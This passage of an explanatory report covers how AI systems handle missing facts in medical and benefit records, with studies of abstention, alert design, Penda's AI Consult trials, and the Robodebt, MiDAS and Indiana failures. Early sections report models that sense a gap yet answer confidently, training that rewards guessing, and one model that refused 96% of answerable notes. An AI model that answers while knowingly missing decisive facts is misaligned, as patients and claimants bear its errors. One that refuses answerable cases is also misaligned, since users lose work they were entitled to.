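One explanation is that training rewards guessing. Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead lost four points, answering would be better than abstaining only if the model were more than 80% likely to be right, by the same reasoning as Chow's rule.

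Kirichenko and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. They tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model, saved after each stage of training. The model abstained less after the last stage, which rewarded correct answers to maths problems and other tasks that software can check. Giving another model more time to reason made its answers more accurate but didn't improve its abstention, which got worse on one set of problems.

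Rewards can't be the whole explanation, because Tülu's ability to spot missing details had already dropped sharply at an earlier stage, when it learned from example answers. The researchers suggest that few of those examples lacked necessary details. Li and colleagues and Braitsch and colleagues similarly suggest that exam questions and published cases nearly always contain the facts needed to answer them, so a model that learns from them gets little practice in finding out what is missing. This is plausible, but neither team trained a model on incomplete cases to see whether its behaviour changed.

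Watanabe and colleagues point to a more basic problem, which is that language models learn to predict likely text and so may default to the most likely value of a missing item. Checking whether a record settles a decision requires considering unlikely values too. Doctors' notes may reinforce this tendency because they often leave out normal findings, so a model that learns from them may treat any unmentioned condition as absent.

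Models also appear to sometimes detect a gap without reporting it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable, even when they don't abstain. This fits *AgentAbstain*, where most of the agents' failures came after they had seen the problem. These findings also suggest that better instructions might help more than further medical or legal knowledge.

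### What helps

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that it may decline to decide. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that adding an explicit option to abstain made models abstain more safely on medical questions. Larger models and advanced prompting methods brought little improvement. General warnings to be careful seem less useful, since the threat of prison in ClinDet-Bench had a modest effect.

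Telling the model how to check for gaps, as the worked examples in ClinDet-Bench did, works better. Someone has to write these instructions for each kind of decision, and Watanabe and colleagues object that patients and other non-experts can't do that. The objection matters for a public chatbot, but a hospital or benefits office makes the same kinds of decisions every day and can have an expert write the instructions once.

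Afane and colleagues turned this approach into a series of steps called SPEC. The software first finds the passages of law and guidance that apply. A language model turns them into a checklist of required facts. It then compares the checklist with the case, and either quotes the passage that meets each requirement or marks the requirement as unaddressed. In a further step, the system reviews this work and assesses whether any gap could affect the outcome. If none could, it decides the claim. Otherwise, it lists the facts the office needs to find out.

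Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC got 89% of both complete and incomplete cases right. With the simple prompt, the same model had recognised 8% of incomplete cases. Combining the checklist, comparison and review in one prompt reduced overall accuracy from 89% to 78%. With GPT-5.2, other prompting methods caught 84–96% of incomplete cases when instructions about gaps were added, but their accuracy on complete cases fell to 50–74%. SPEC costs more to run than a single prompt, and the researchers haven't tested it on real claims. An 11% error rate would be too high for deciding claims without review, but the list of missing facts could save a caseworker time.

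Developers can also train a model to recognise gaps. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) describes a system that works out the order of events in clinical notes. The researchers trained a small language model to recognise whether the necessary evidence was available. The trained model answered for 148 of 150 intact notes and abstained on 297 of 300 notes from which the researchers had removed or masked the evidence. An earlier version without this training abstained on 96% of the intact notes, which made it safe but useless. These results are impressive, but a model trained on artificial gaps may learn to recognise the way researchers make them, so a clinic would need to test it on notes that were incomplete to begin with.

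Other training methods aim to improve how a model responds after it notices a gap. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a small model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and then explaining what would make them answerable. *ALFA* (2025) trains models to ask better clinical questions and tests them in MediQ with the rest of the system unchanged, so any change in accuracy comes from the questions.

Ordinary code can also make the final decision from a model's findings. In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026), a small model, Qwen3 14B, correctly flagged that it had no applicable rule for one item on a bill, but still marked the whole bill as supported. Code that combined the model's findings by fixed rules returned the correct result, "not evaluable".

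The same system required an exact quote as evidence for each finding, and this check worked much less well. It blocked 21 of the models' findings, 19 of which were correct. In one case, according to the notes, the doctor had not carried out an examination listed on the bill. The model spotted the contradiction but didn't supply the quote, so the code reported that it couldn't evaluate the bill instead of rejecting the charge. An office using this check could have the software ask the model once more for the quote before sending the case to a person.

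## How should gaps be shown to staff, and what happens when they are?

A system usually can't fill a gap it finds, so it has to flag it to staff. How they respond depends partly on the flag's wording, how many other flags they have seen that day and whether they can get the missing fact.

### What a useful flag contains

A useful flag names the missing fact, lists where the system looked, explains whether the fact could change the decision and identifies who can supply it. For the woman with pneumonia whose allergy box is blank, a bad flag might read:

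> Caution: this record may be incomplete. Please review before prescribing.

This is true of almost every patient's record, so it gives the doctor no reason to treat this one differently. A better flag would read:

> It is not known whether she is allergic to penicillin. The allergy box is blank and the medicine list does not mention an allergy. One handwritten line in the faxed letter is illegible (view line). Amoxicillin could be dangerous if she is allergic. Ask her about past reactions to antibiotics. If she can't say, phone the hospital that sent the letter.

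The doctor can act on this in half a minute. "Allergy unknown" is also safer than "no allergies found", which a busy reader could take to mean that the woman has none. The list of places searched shows the doctor what the system did not search, such as her pharmacy's records.

An AI system doesn't need to flag gaps that can't affect the decision, just as it doesn't need to ask about them. Flagging them would take up the doctor's attention without improving the decision.

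A flag can also go to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about new patients whose home medicines nobody has verified. Pharmacists and physicians share the job of verifying them, and if a physician starts before the pharmacists have finished their part, the alert goes to the physician even though the pharmacists are due to fill the gap.

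The doctor also needs a way to record the outcome. If the record shows that the woman couldn't remember which antibiotic gave her a rash, the next doctor can try the other hospital instead of asking her again.

### Links from values to their source

If each extracted value links to the line of text or part of the page image it came from, a reviewer can catch invented and misread values. She can also check the context, since a correctly copied blood pressure may come from an earlier visit, and an allergy in the notes may be the patient's father's.

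Links are less useful when the right answer depends on several documents. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models fill in a US heart registry from unprocessed hospital records. Hospitals normally pay trained abstractors to answer the registry's questions about each patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the harder questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones, together producing 4,214 answers for 25 patients. Two abstractors independently answered every question, then resolved their disagreements.

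The abstractors agreed with each other on about 98% of questions before any discussion. The models' answers matched the abstractors' final answer exactly in 87% of cases and partly in another 2%. Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Number of questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a drug was given or an event occurred | 62 | 96% |
| Whether the patient has a condition | 41 | 95% |
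| Names, dates of birth and similar details | 18 | 94% |
| Laboratory results and measurements | 10 | 90% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 77% |
| Timing of events | 4 | 62% |

For the patient's time of arrival, accuracy was only 20%, even though the model had the whole record for that question. The triage note, the ambulance crew's handover and the nurse's first entry can each give a different time. If the system linked only to the triage note, the reviewer would see a correctly copied time but no sign that the other two documents gave different times. For questions like this, the system should link to every candidate answer it found, including those it rejected.

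A link can't prove that something, such as an allergy, is absent from the file either, because no single line can show that the rest of the file doesn't mention it. The system can only list what it searched, and the list may be long. In a pilot with three patients, Matheson and colleagues found an average of 89 possible sources for each question about a patient's history, and the model could answer from fewer than half of them. A flag would have to group these sources, for example as "all clinic letters since 2023", with the full list one click away.

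The models were told to answer when confident and otherwise decline, but they declined only 43 times, or 1%, and gave about nine wrong answers for each time they declined. A hospital would do better to choose which answers to check by the type of question than to rely on the models to decline. Interpretation and timing questions make up 17% of those in the table but, judging by the averages, account for about half of the errors.

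These figures come from few patients and only four timing questions. Carta Healthcare, which supplies abstractors, conducted the study. It employs two of the four researchers, and the other two advise it. The 98% agreement between abstractors is for all questions combined, so the abstractors may have disagreed more often on the hard ones.

### When the system withholds its answer

When an AI system hands a decision to a person, what she is shown can affect her accuracy, and so the system's performance. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* with a yes-or-no task from wildlife conservation. They varied whether people were told that the system had deferred to them and whether they saw its prediction. Each had its own significant effect on accuracy. Researchers who simulate handovers often assume instead that people decide just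 as they would have without the system.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with 259 clinicians from nine US states. It used the records of 45 real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, which is often due to pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each has its own standard treatment. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, half of the clinicians saw all of a model's predictions. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that were likely to mislead them.

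The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by looking at the true diagnoses. They withheld all the wrong ones and a few right ones, so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. The table covers only decisions about the conditions affected:

| | Right decisions | Gave a treatment the patient didn't need | Missed a treatment the patient needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
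| Misleading predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Misleading predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Showing the misleading predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 points. Reading each patient's details before seeing the predictions did not protect them from relying too much on the system. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when no AI was involved.

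One possible reason is that clinicians took the lack of a prediction for pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease. The team had tried to prevent this by making each clinician confirm beforehand that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The displayed predictions may also have drawn attention to the other diagnoses. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed too, though it doesn't readily explain why only missed treatments increased.

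Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that training might help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was not designed to compare these groups.

These clinicians had complete case files, and the model deferred without showing a reason. When a record is incomplete, the system can often show one, such as "Pneumonia was not assessed because the file has no chest X-ray. It remains possible." This would address the likely misunderstanding as the doctor decides, whereas clinicians in the study received a single explanation at the start. The experiment did not test such a message, so a hospital would need to.

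### Why staff override alerts

Staff may ignore even a well-written flag if they see too many. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, reports that clinicians in different health systems override between 49% and 96% of alerts about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. They also pay less attention to each one when a visit produces more alerts. At one large academic hospital, a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later evaluation found 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily.

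False alarms can get clinicians into the habit of overriding alerts, so that they dismiss true ones too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this problem for medication alerts, including allergy alerts. A system that flags every blank field would probably produce the same habit.

Staff respond more often to alerts that interrupt them more strongly. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* found that, in one hospital's prescription checks, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1% (517 of 52,146). The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so some of the difference may reflect how serious the problems were. Still, a gap that could kill a patient shouldn't appear as a reminder.

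Making every flag mandatory would be a mistake. It would add interruptions, and a clinician who can't continue until the allergy field has an entry may pick "No known allergy" just to get past the screen, as in Medplum's example of a sprained wrist. A mandatory flag therefore needs to accept "unknown" as an answer, and the software should then steer the doctor away from penicillins until someone finds out whether the patient is allergic to them.

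An override doesn't always mean that a clinician ignored the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which fired 1,243 times. Clinicians overrode it in 60% of cases, and usually chose a reason that involved getting more information:

| Reason for the override | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|
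| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 22.7% |
| Will review the chart | 15.1% |
| Will discuss with the patient | 14.4% |
| Other | 6.5% |
| Will order a different dose | 0.9% |

Staff gave one of the first three reasons for nearly nine in ten overrides. These overrides may have been sensible responses to an alert that recommended treatment on too little evidence, although choosing "will review chart" from a menu doesn't prove that anyone reviewed it. If the alert had offered to schedule a second reading, the hospital could have counted these responses as successes and seen which readings staff completed.

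Clinicians may also know something that makes an alert less relevant. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients who are genetically slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts overall, but 60% when the patient had already taken a drug of this type and about 4% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug before without trouble could take it again. The overall rate does not show this difference, so an office that monitors its flags should look at which ones staff override and why.

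### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has one of the largest deployments of a language model that checks patient records during visits. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and often work without a doctor to consult. The tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes a section, such as the patient's history or the diagnosis. It then shows a green tick if there is no concern, a yellow bell that the officer can choose to open, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

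*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda decided which gaps should trigger a red alert. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always did, because officers need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Missing details of the patient's history triggered too many red alerts at first. The requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed the officers' note-taking too drastically, so Penda made the rule more lenient. Penda also stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics couldn't carry out.

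Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After a first month of getting used to it, officers with the tool made fewer errors of every kind:

| Kind of error | Reduction | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
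| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The largest improvement was in history-taking, where a prompt about missing facts should help most. But the physicians judged only the notes, and some officers may have asked the same questions as before and typed more of the answers. Notes were longer in the group with the tool. Fuller notes would still help the next person who opens the record. The physicians also agreed only modestly with each other about what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its staff were among the researchers.

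Installing the tool had little effect on how officers responded to red alerts. At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the other group, where the software logged the alerts without showing them. Penda then fixed technical faults, coached officers individually and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% lower afterwards.

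The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, a large difference for a busy clinic. Visits in which the tool made few checks took about the same time in both groups, which suggests that officers spent the extra minutes acting on its advice.

Staff at the same clinics could also rely on the tool too much. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the tool. Officers ignored much of the tool's advice, leaving their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations, over half, ended up in the final record. In another 118 cases, the final version fully removed a risk present in the officer's first notes.

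A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured whether patients got better. It followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a small benefit.

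The trial did confirm that records improved. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. They also judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of the 1,000 red alerts they examined. Officers fully followed 19.5% of these alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so these results may be closer to what would happen in an ordinary clinic than the results after Penda's coaching. Median visits lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

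The right prompt can matter a great deal to an individual patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda officer heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a defect. The officer credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it on any other day and sent the child home.

Most research elsewhere in Africa has been about answering health workers' questions. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians. A Nigerian study, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, compares workers' replies with and without a language model. Such studies can show whether a model answers a question well as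 asked. Penda's results are more directly relevant to incomplete records, because the model had to detect what an officer had left out and the officer had to decide whether to act on it.

### What checking costs in an office

Offices usually introduce these tools to save time, and careful checking takes up some of the time saved. Probation officers in England and Wales use Justice Transcribe to record and summarise meetings with people they supervise. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, a case study published in October 2026, presents the tool as a way to free time for work that protects the public and helps people stop offending. In an early pilot, the Ministry of Justice reported that officers spent 75% less time taking notes. One officer with ten appointments in a day finished all the notes before going home at 8 pm, which had never happened before.

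According to *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), the tool summarised more than 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and July 2026 and saved about 200,000 hours, or about ten minutes per meeting. The ministry calls the figure illustrative. It doesn't account for the quality of the summaries, so it can't show how much time went into correcting them or what mistakes remained.

If the ten minutes saved don't account for checking, an officer who spends three minutes comparing each summary with her memory of the meeting saves only seven, and the total saving falls to 140,000 hours. If she replays a half-hour recording, she loses 20 minutes. She could replay only the statements that matter, such as a new address or a threat to a former partner, if each line of the summary linked to the matching moment in the recording. Because the easiest way to increase the saving is to stop checking, an office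 that reports hours saved should measure checking time as well.

The officer was at the meeting, so she may notice that the summary leaves out a remark about drinking, while a manager who reads it a month later can't. Her memory fades, so she should check the summary the same day. McClory-Tiarks (2026) proposes a framework for AI in probation that covers the decision to adopt a tool, regular review of its effects and its withdrawal if harm emerges. The regular review could include comparing a sample of summaries with their recordings, since omissions are otherwise hard to see.

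### When the reviewer has the same incomplete file

Organisations often describe human review as their main safeguard, and some laws require human oversight. A reviewer who has only the same file as the system can catch some errors, but can't see information that is missing from the file. The registry abstractors worked from patients' records, as the models did, and were much better at reconciling conflicting documents. A caseworker can notice that the software has misread a payslip or attached it to the wrong person, but only if the payslip is in the file. In three of the twelve patient safety reports from Penda's 2025 study, Korom and colleagues concluded that the tool could not have helped because staff had never entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete. A second clinician reading the same notes could not have helped either.

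Suppose a benefits system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. In 60 of these it misread or overlooked something in the file, and in the other 40 the decisive fact isn't in the file. A reviewer who sees only the file might catch 48 of the first 60 and none of the other 40, which leaves 52 wrong decisions. If she can also phone claimants and employers, and gets the missing fact in 30 of the 40 cases, 22 remain. When the fact is missing from the file, phoning helps claimants more than having a second or third person read it.

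The staff member might also notice that a fact is missing and hold back the decision without finding it out. To do that, she needs the authority to leave a case open and enough time to look. If the office expects her to approve 20 decisions an hour, she has three minutes for each, and a phone call to an employer will put her behind. The system's answer makes the gap harder to notice, because a letter that states an income of £1,650 doesn't show that the figure is based on three payslips out of four. A flag on the first line would help her notice it.

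An office can test its review process by taking a sample of closed files, removing one decisive page from each, running them through the system and counting how often reviewers notice the gap. It can also record how often a review leads to a new document, a phone call or a corrected entry. If reviewers approve nearly every decision and almost never obtain a new fact, the office has little reason to believe they would catch a missing payslip.

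## What has happened when benefit offices automated decisions on missing records?

Australia, Michigan and Indiana each automated benefit decisions with a fixed rule for missing facts, and inquiries, audits and courts later examined the results. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an average where people's fortnightly income was missing. Michigan's MiDAS system treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud. Indiana's welfare offices treated a missing document as a failure to cooperate, even when the office had lost it. None of these systems used a language model, but an AI system that reads benefit files also needs a rule for missing facts.

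### Australia: an average in place of fortnightly income

Australia pays income support every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office often has only the total an employer paid someone over a longer period, such as a year. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used these totals to look for people it had overpaid.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme worked. Software compared the income an employer had reported with the income the person had declared. If the two differed, the department wrote to ask the person to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period the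 employer had given. If this average was too high for the benefit she had received, the department demanded repayment and could add a 10% penalty. It could also take the money from her current benefits or tax refund.

The department had compared these records for years, but only to decide which cases to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply exact pay details. Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from its first three financial years alone. Recipients had to find the pay details themselves, sometimes from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed.

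Many people never replied. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact, and the department often had only an old address for people who had stopped claiming. Others logged on and confirmed the employer's total because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that the software would then average it.

The royal commission concluded that the method broke social security law and was often inaccurate, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Official claims about the method's accuracy did not show how often it was wrong. The royal commission found that a minister had defended the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right", as quoted in the Goulburn Post.

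Government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, but the Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they prepared that proposal. It found that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme complied with the law. Outside investigators, like caseworkers, can reach the wrong conclusion if someone withholds the decisive document.

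The scheme ended soon after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the department had by then raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that it had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. The Conversation says the government agreed in 2020 to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest.

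In June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young reports about 125,000 registered claimants in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Payments to people who chose an individual assessment are not due to start until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government originally expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

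### How an average creates a debt

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in those fortnights. Her average income over the year is

$$\frac{13 \times 2{,}000 + 13 \times 0}{26} = 1{,}000$$

Suppose also that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. These rates are invented, but they show how the error arises:

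| | Actual income | Averaged income | Benefit paid | Benefit due on the average | Alleged overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 | Not claimed | $0 |
| Each of 13 fortnights out of work | $0 | $1,000 | $600 | $200 | $400 |

The software would claim that she owes $5,200, or $5,720 with the penalty. She owes nothing.

The average is $1,000 too low in the first half of the year and $1,000 too high in the second. These errors cancel out over the year, but she claimed benefits only in the second half, so the average overstates her income for the whole period of her claim. This pattern is common because people tend to claim when they earn little. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averages are especially unreliable for students, because Australia's academic year doesn't match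 its tax year.

Averaging can also miss a real debt. Suppose a man receives the same benefit all year and declares no income, but his employer reports paying him $5,200 that year. The average is $200 a fortnight, which is too low to affect the benefit, so the software finds no overpayment. If he actually earned the money in four fortnights at $1,300 each, he received $550 too much in benefits each time, or $2,200 in total.

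The employer's total shows that the man failed to declare some income, but under these rates he could owe anything from nothing to $2,200, depending on when he earned it. The total therefore didn't make the decision determinable. It gave the department a good reason to ask for the fortnightly figures, which is how staff had used such totals before Robodebt.

### Michigan: silence as evidence of fraud

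In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and penalise fraud. When information in a claim conflicted, the system sent out a questionnaire. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) later told auditors that the questionnaire was meant to resolve the conflict and establish whether the claimant had intentionally misrepresented something. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) cites an advocacy group's account that claimants had ten days to respond. If no answer arrived in time, the system could find that the claimant had committed fraud. The agency then demanded roughly five times the benefits the claimant had received.

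Silence is evidence of fraud only if people who commit fraud are less likely to reply than people who don't. Suppose that 5% of those who get a questionnaire have committed fraud, and that 70% of them don't reply. Suppose that 60% of the others don't reply either, which is the share who made no contact in the Australian pilots. Then

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{no reply}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.7}{0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.95 \times 0.6} \approx 0.058$$

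The lack of a reply raises the probability of fraud from 5% to only 5.8%. People may not reply because they have moved, have stopped checking an online account or don't understand the question.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed its decisions. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a total of roughly 50,000 cases decided between October 2013 and August 2015, involving about 40,000 people. It separates cases that the computer decided alone from those that involved staff. The 93% in the table comes from the Associated Press (2017).

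| Who made the decision | Cases | Wrong or reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Computer with some staff involvement | About 28,000 | 47.5% of the 14,454 reviewed by May 2017 |

Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, though the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the accusations were not upheld on review.

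In 72% of the 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement, the agency had again relied on an average, spreading a claimant's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who worked for the first six weeks and claimed benefits for the next seven would then appear to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. In another 15% of reversals, staff reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% the agency already held relevant information that had arrived after its decision. In these roughly 1,500 cases, the agency could have avoided the accusation by contacting the claimant or waiting for the information to arrive.

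A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was entitled to the money. The agency reversed cases based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers were often reluctant to do, so some of these claimants may have been overpaid. The agency had at first counted missing weekly wages against claimants, and giving them the benefit of the doubt is a much better default for an accusation of fraud.

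By May 2017, the agency had paid back $722,093 in this second group. It owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases, partly because it had often never collected the penalty. Route Fifty reports that later lawsuits led to further repayments and damages. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes an audit that found the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. Without this, even a claimant who replied on time might not know which fact to correct.

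### Indiana: lost documents as a failure to cooperate

Indiana's system covered food aid (SNAP, often called food stamps), health insurance (Medicaid) and cash for families with children (TANF), all for people on low incomes. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise how it handled claims. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), the new system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties. It started in 12 counties in October 2007, and the last ones joined in May 2008.

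People in those counties no longer had their own caseworker. They applied online or by phone, and sent their documents to be scanned into an electronic file. If a required document was not in the file by the deadline, the state refused the application or stopped the benefit. The Indiana Court of Appeals' *Sheila Perdue, et al. v. Anne W. Murphy, et al* (2010) quotes a typical reason from the state's letters, "FAILURE TO COOPERATE IN ESTABLISHING ELIGIBILITY". The letters didn't necessarily identify the missing document, and the Indiana Supreme Court's *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012) later held that they explained too little.

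The claimants' lawyers listed four ways in which the office could wrongly count a document as missing and then blame the claimant in its letter. The office might have no record of a document the claimant had sent, or might reject one that contained the same information as the one it wanted. It might also have failed to ask for the document properly, or have had no right to ask for it.

The Court of Appeals gives an estimate that 1.2% of documents remained un-indexed, meaning that nobody had linked them to a case. That sounds low, but the ACLU, which brought the case, says that claimants had to send as many as 20 to 30 documents and that one missing document was enough for a refusal. If each of 20 documents has an independent 1.2% chance of going astray, the chance of losing at least one is

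$$1 - 0.988^{20} \approx 0.21$$

For a family that sends 30 documents, the chance of at least one being lost is about 30%. The true share of affected families was probably lower, because most would have sent fewer documents, and a failure that loses one page of an envelope often loses the rest. But an office that refuses anyone with a single missing document needs a far lower loss rate than an office that phones to ask for it.

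*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) cites a history of the project in which the backlog of documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. According to that history, call centre workers were so far behind that they sometimes recommended refusals to make their work look timely. A refusal closed the case as quickly as an approval and needed no further documents.

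The rollout stopped before it reached the whole state, so Wu and Meyer could compare counties with and without the new system. They used records of nearly three million recipients and found that enrolment had followed parallel trends in both groups beforehand. One year after the change, it had fallen in the automated counties relative to the others:

| Programme | Fall in enrolment | How often recipients had to prove eligibility again |
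|---|---|---|
| TANF | 24% | Every 6 months, and whenever income changed |
| SNAP | 15% | Every 6 to 12 months |
| Medicaid | 4% | Usually every 12 months |

The programmes that lost the most people were those that asked for evidence most often, and Wu and Meyer attribute much of the difference in losses to how often programmes asked. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the automated counties four years after the state abandoned the system.

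Wu and Meyer's results suggest that enrolment did not fall only because the system removed people who weren't entitled. Existing recipients who dropped out because of the change tended to have lower incomes, less education and more disabilities. The new applicants it kept out, however, were less needy, so someone studying only applications might have concluded that the extra paperwork was directing help to the right people.

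Indiana ended its contract with IBM in December 2009 and returned eligibility work to local offices. The Indiana Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that IBM had materially breached the contract. In 2017, a judge ordered IBM to pay $78 million, after deducting what the state owed the company (Louisville Public Media, 2017). The Supreme Court later affirmed $125 million in direct damages (Indiana Courts, 2019), which went to the state rather than to the families who had lost benefits.

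### Who bears the cost of a gap

| System | Missing fact | What the office assumed | What the claimant had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Income in each fortnight | Equal income in every fortnight | Find payslips up to five years old |
| MiDAS | An answer to the questionnaire | Fraud | Answer within ten days or appeal |
| Indiana | A document in the electronic file | The claimant had not cooperated | Work out what was missing and send it again |

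In each case, the rule shifted the work of finding the fact from the office to people who were often less able to do it. Australia's department could legally require employers to provide pay records, while a former casual worker might be embarrassed to ask an old boss for them. In Indiana, the missing document might already have been in the office's backlog.

Better AI would not have prevented the errors that came from these rules. Robodebt's software had faults, such as counting the same earnings twice when employers' names didn't match, but the averaging worked as intended. A model that read every payslip perfectly would make the same mistake if it were told to average whatever was missing. Even without such an instruction, a language model may decide against a claimant because of a gap in the records, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did in Afane and colleagues' test on unemployment claims.

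Robodebt applied one bad assumption to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stopped it, whereas a caseworker with a bad habit affects only her own few hundred cases. An office that gives one AI model the same instructions in every case also risks repeating a single error across all of them.

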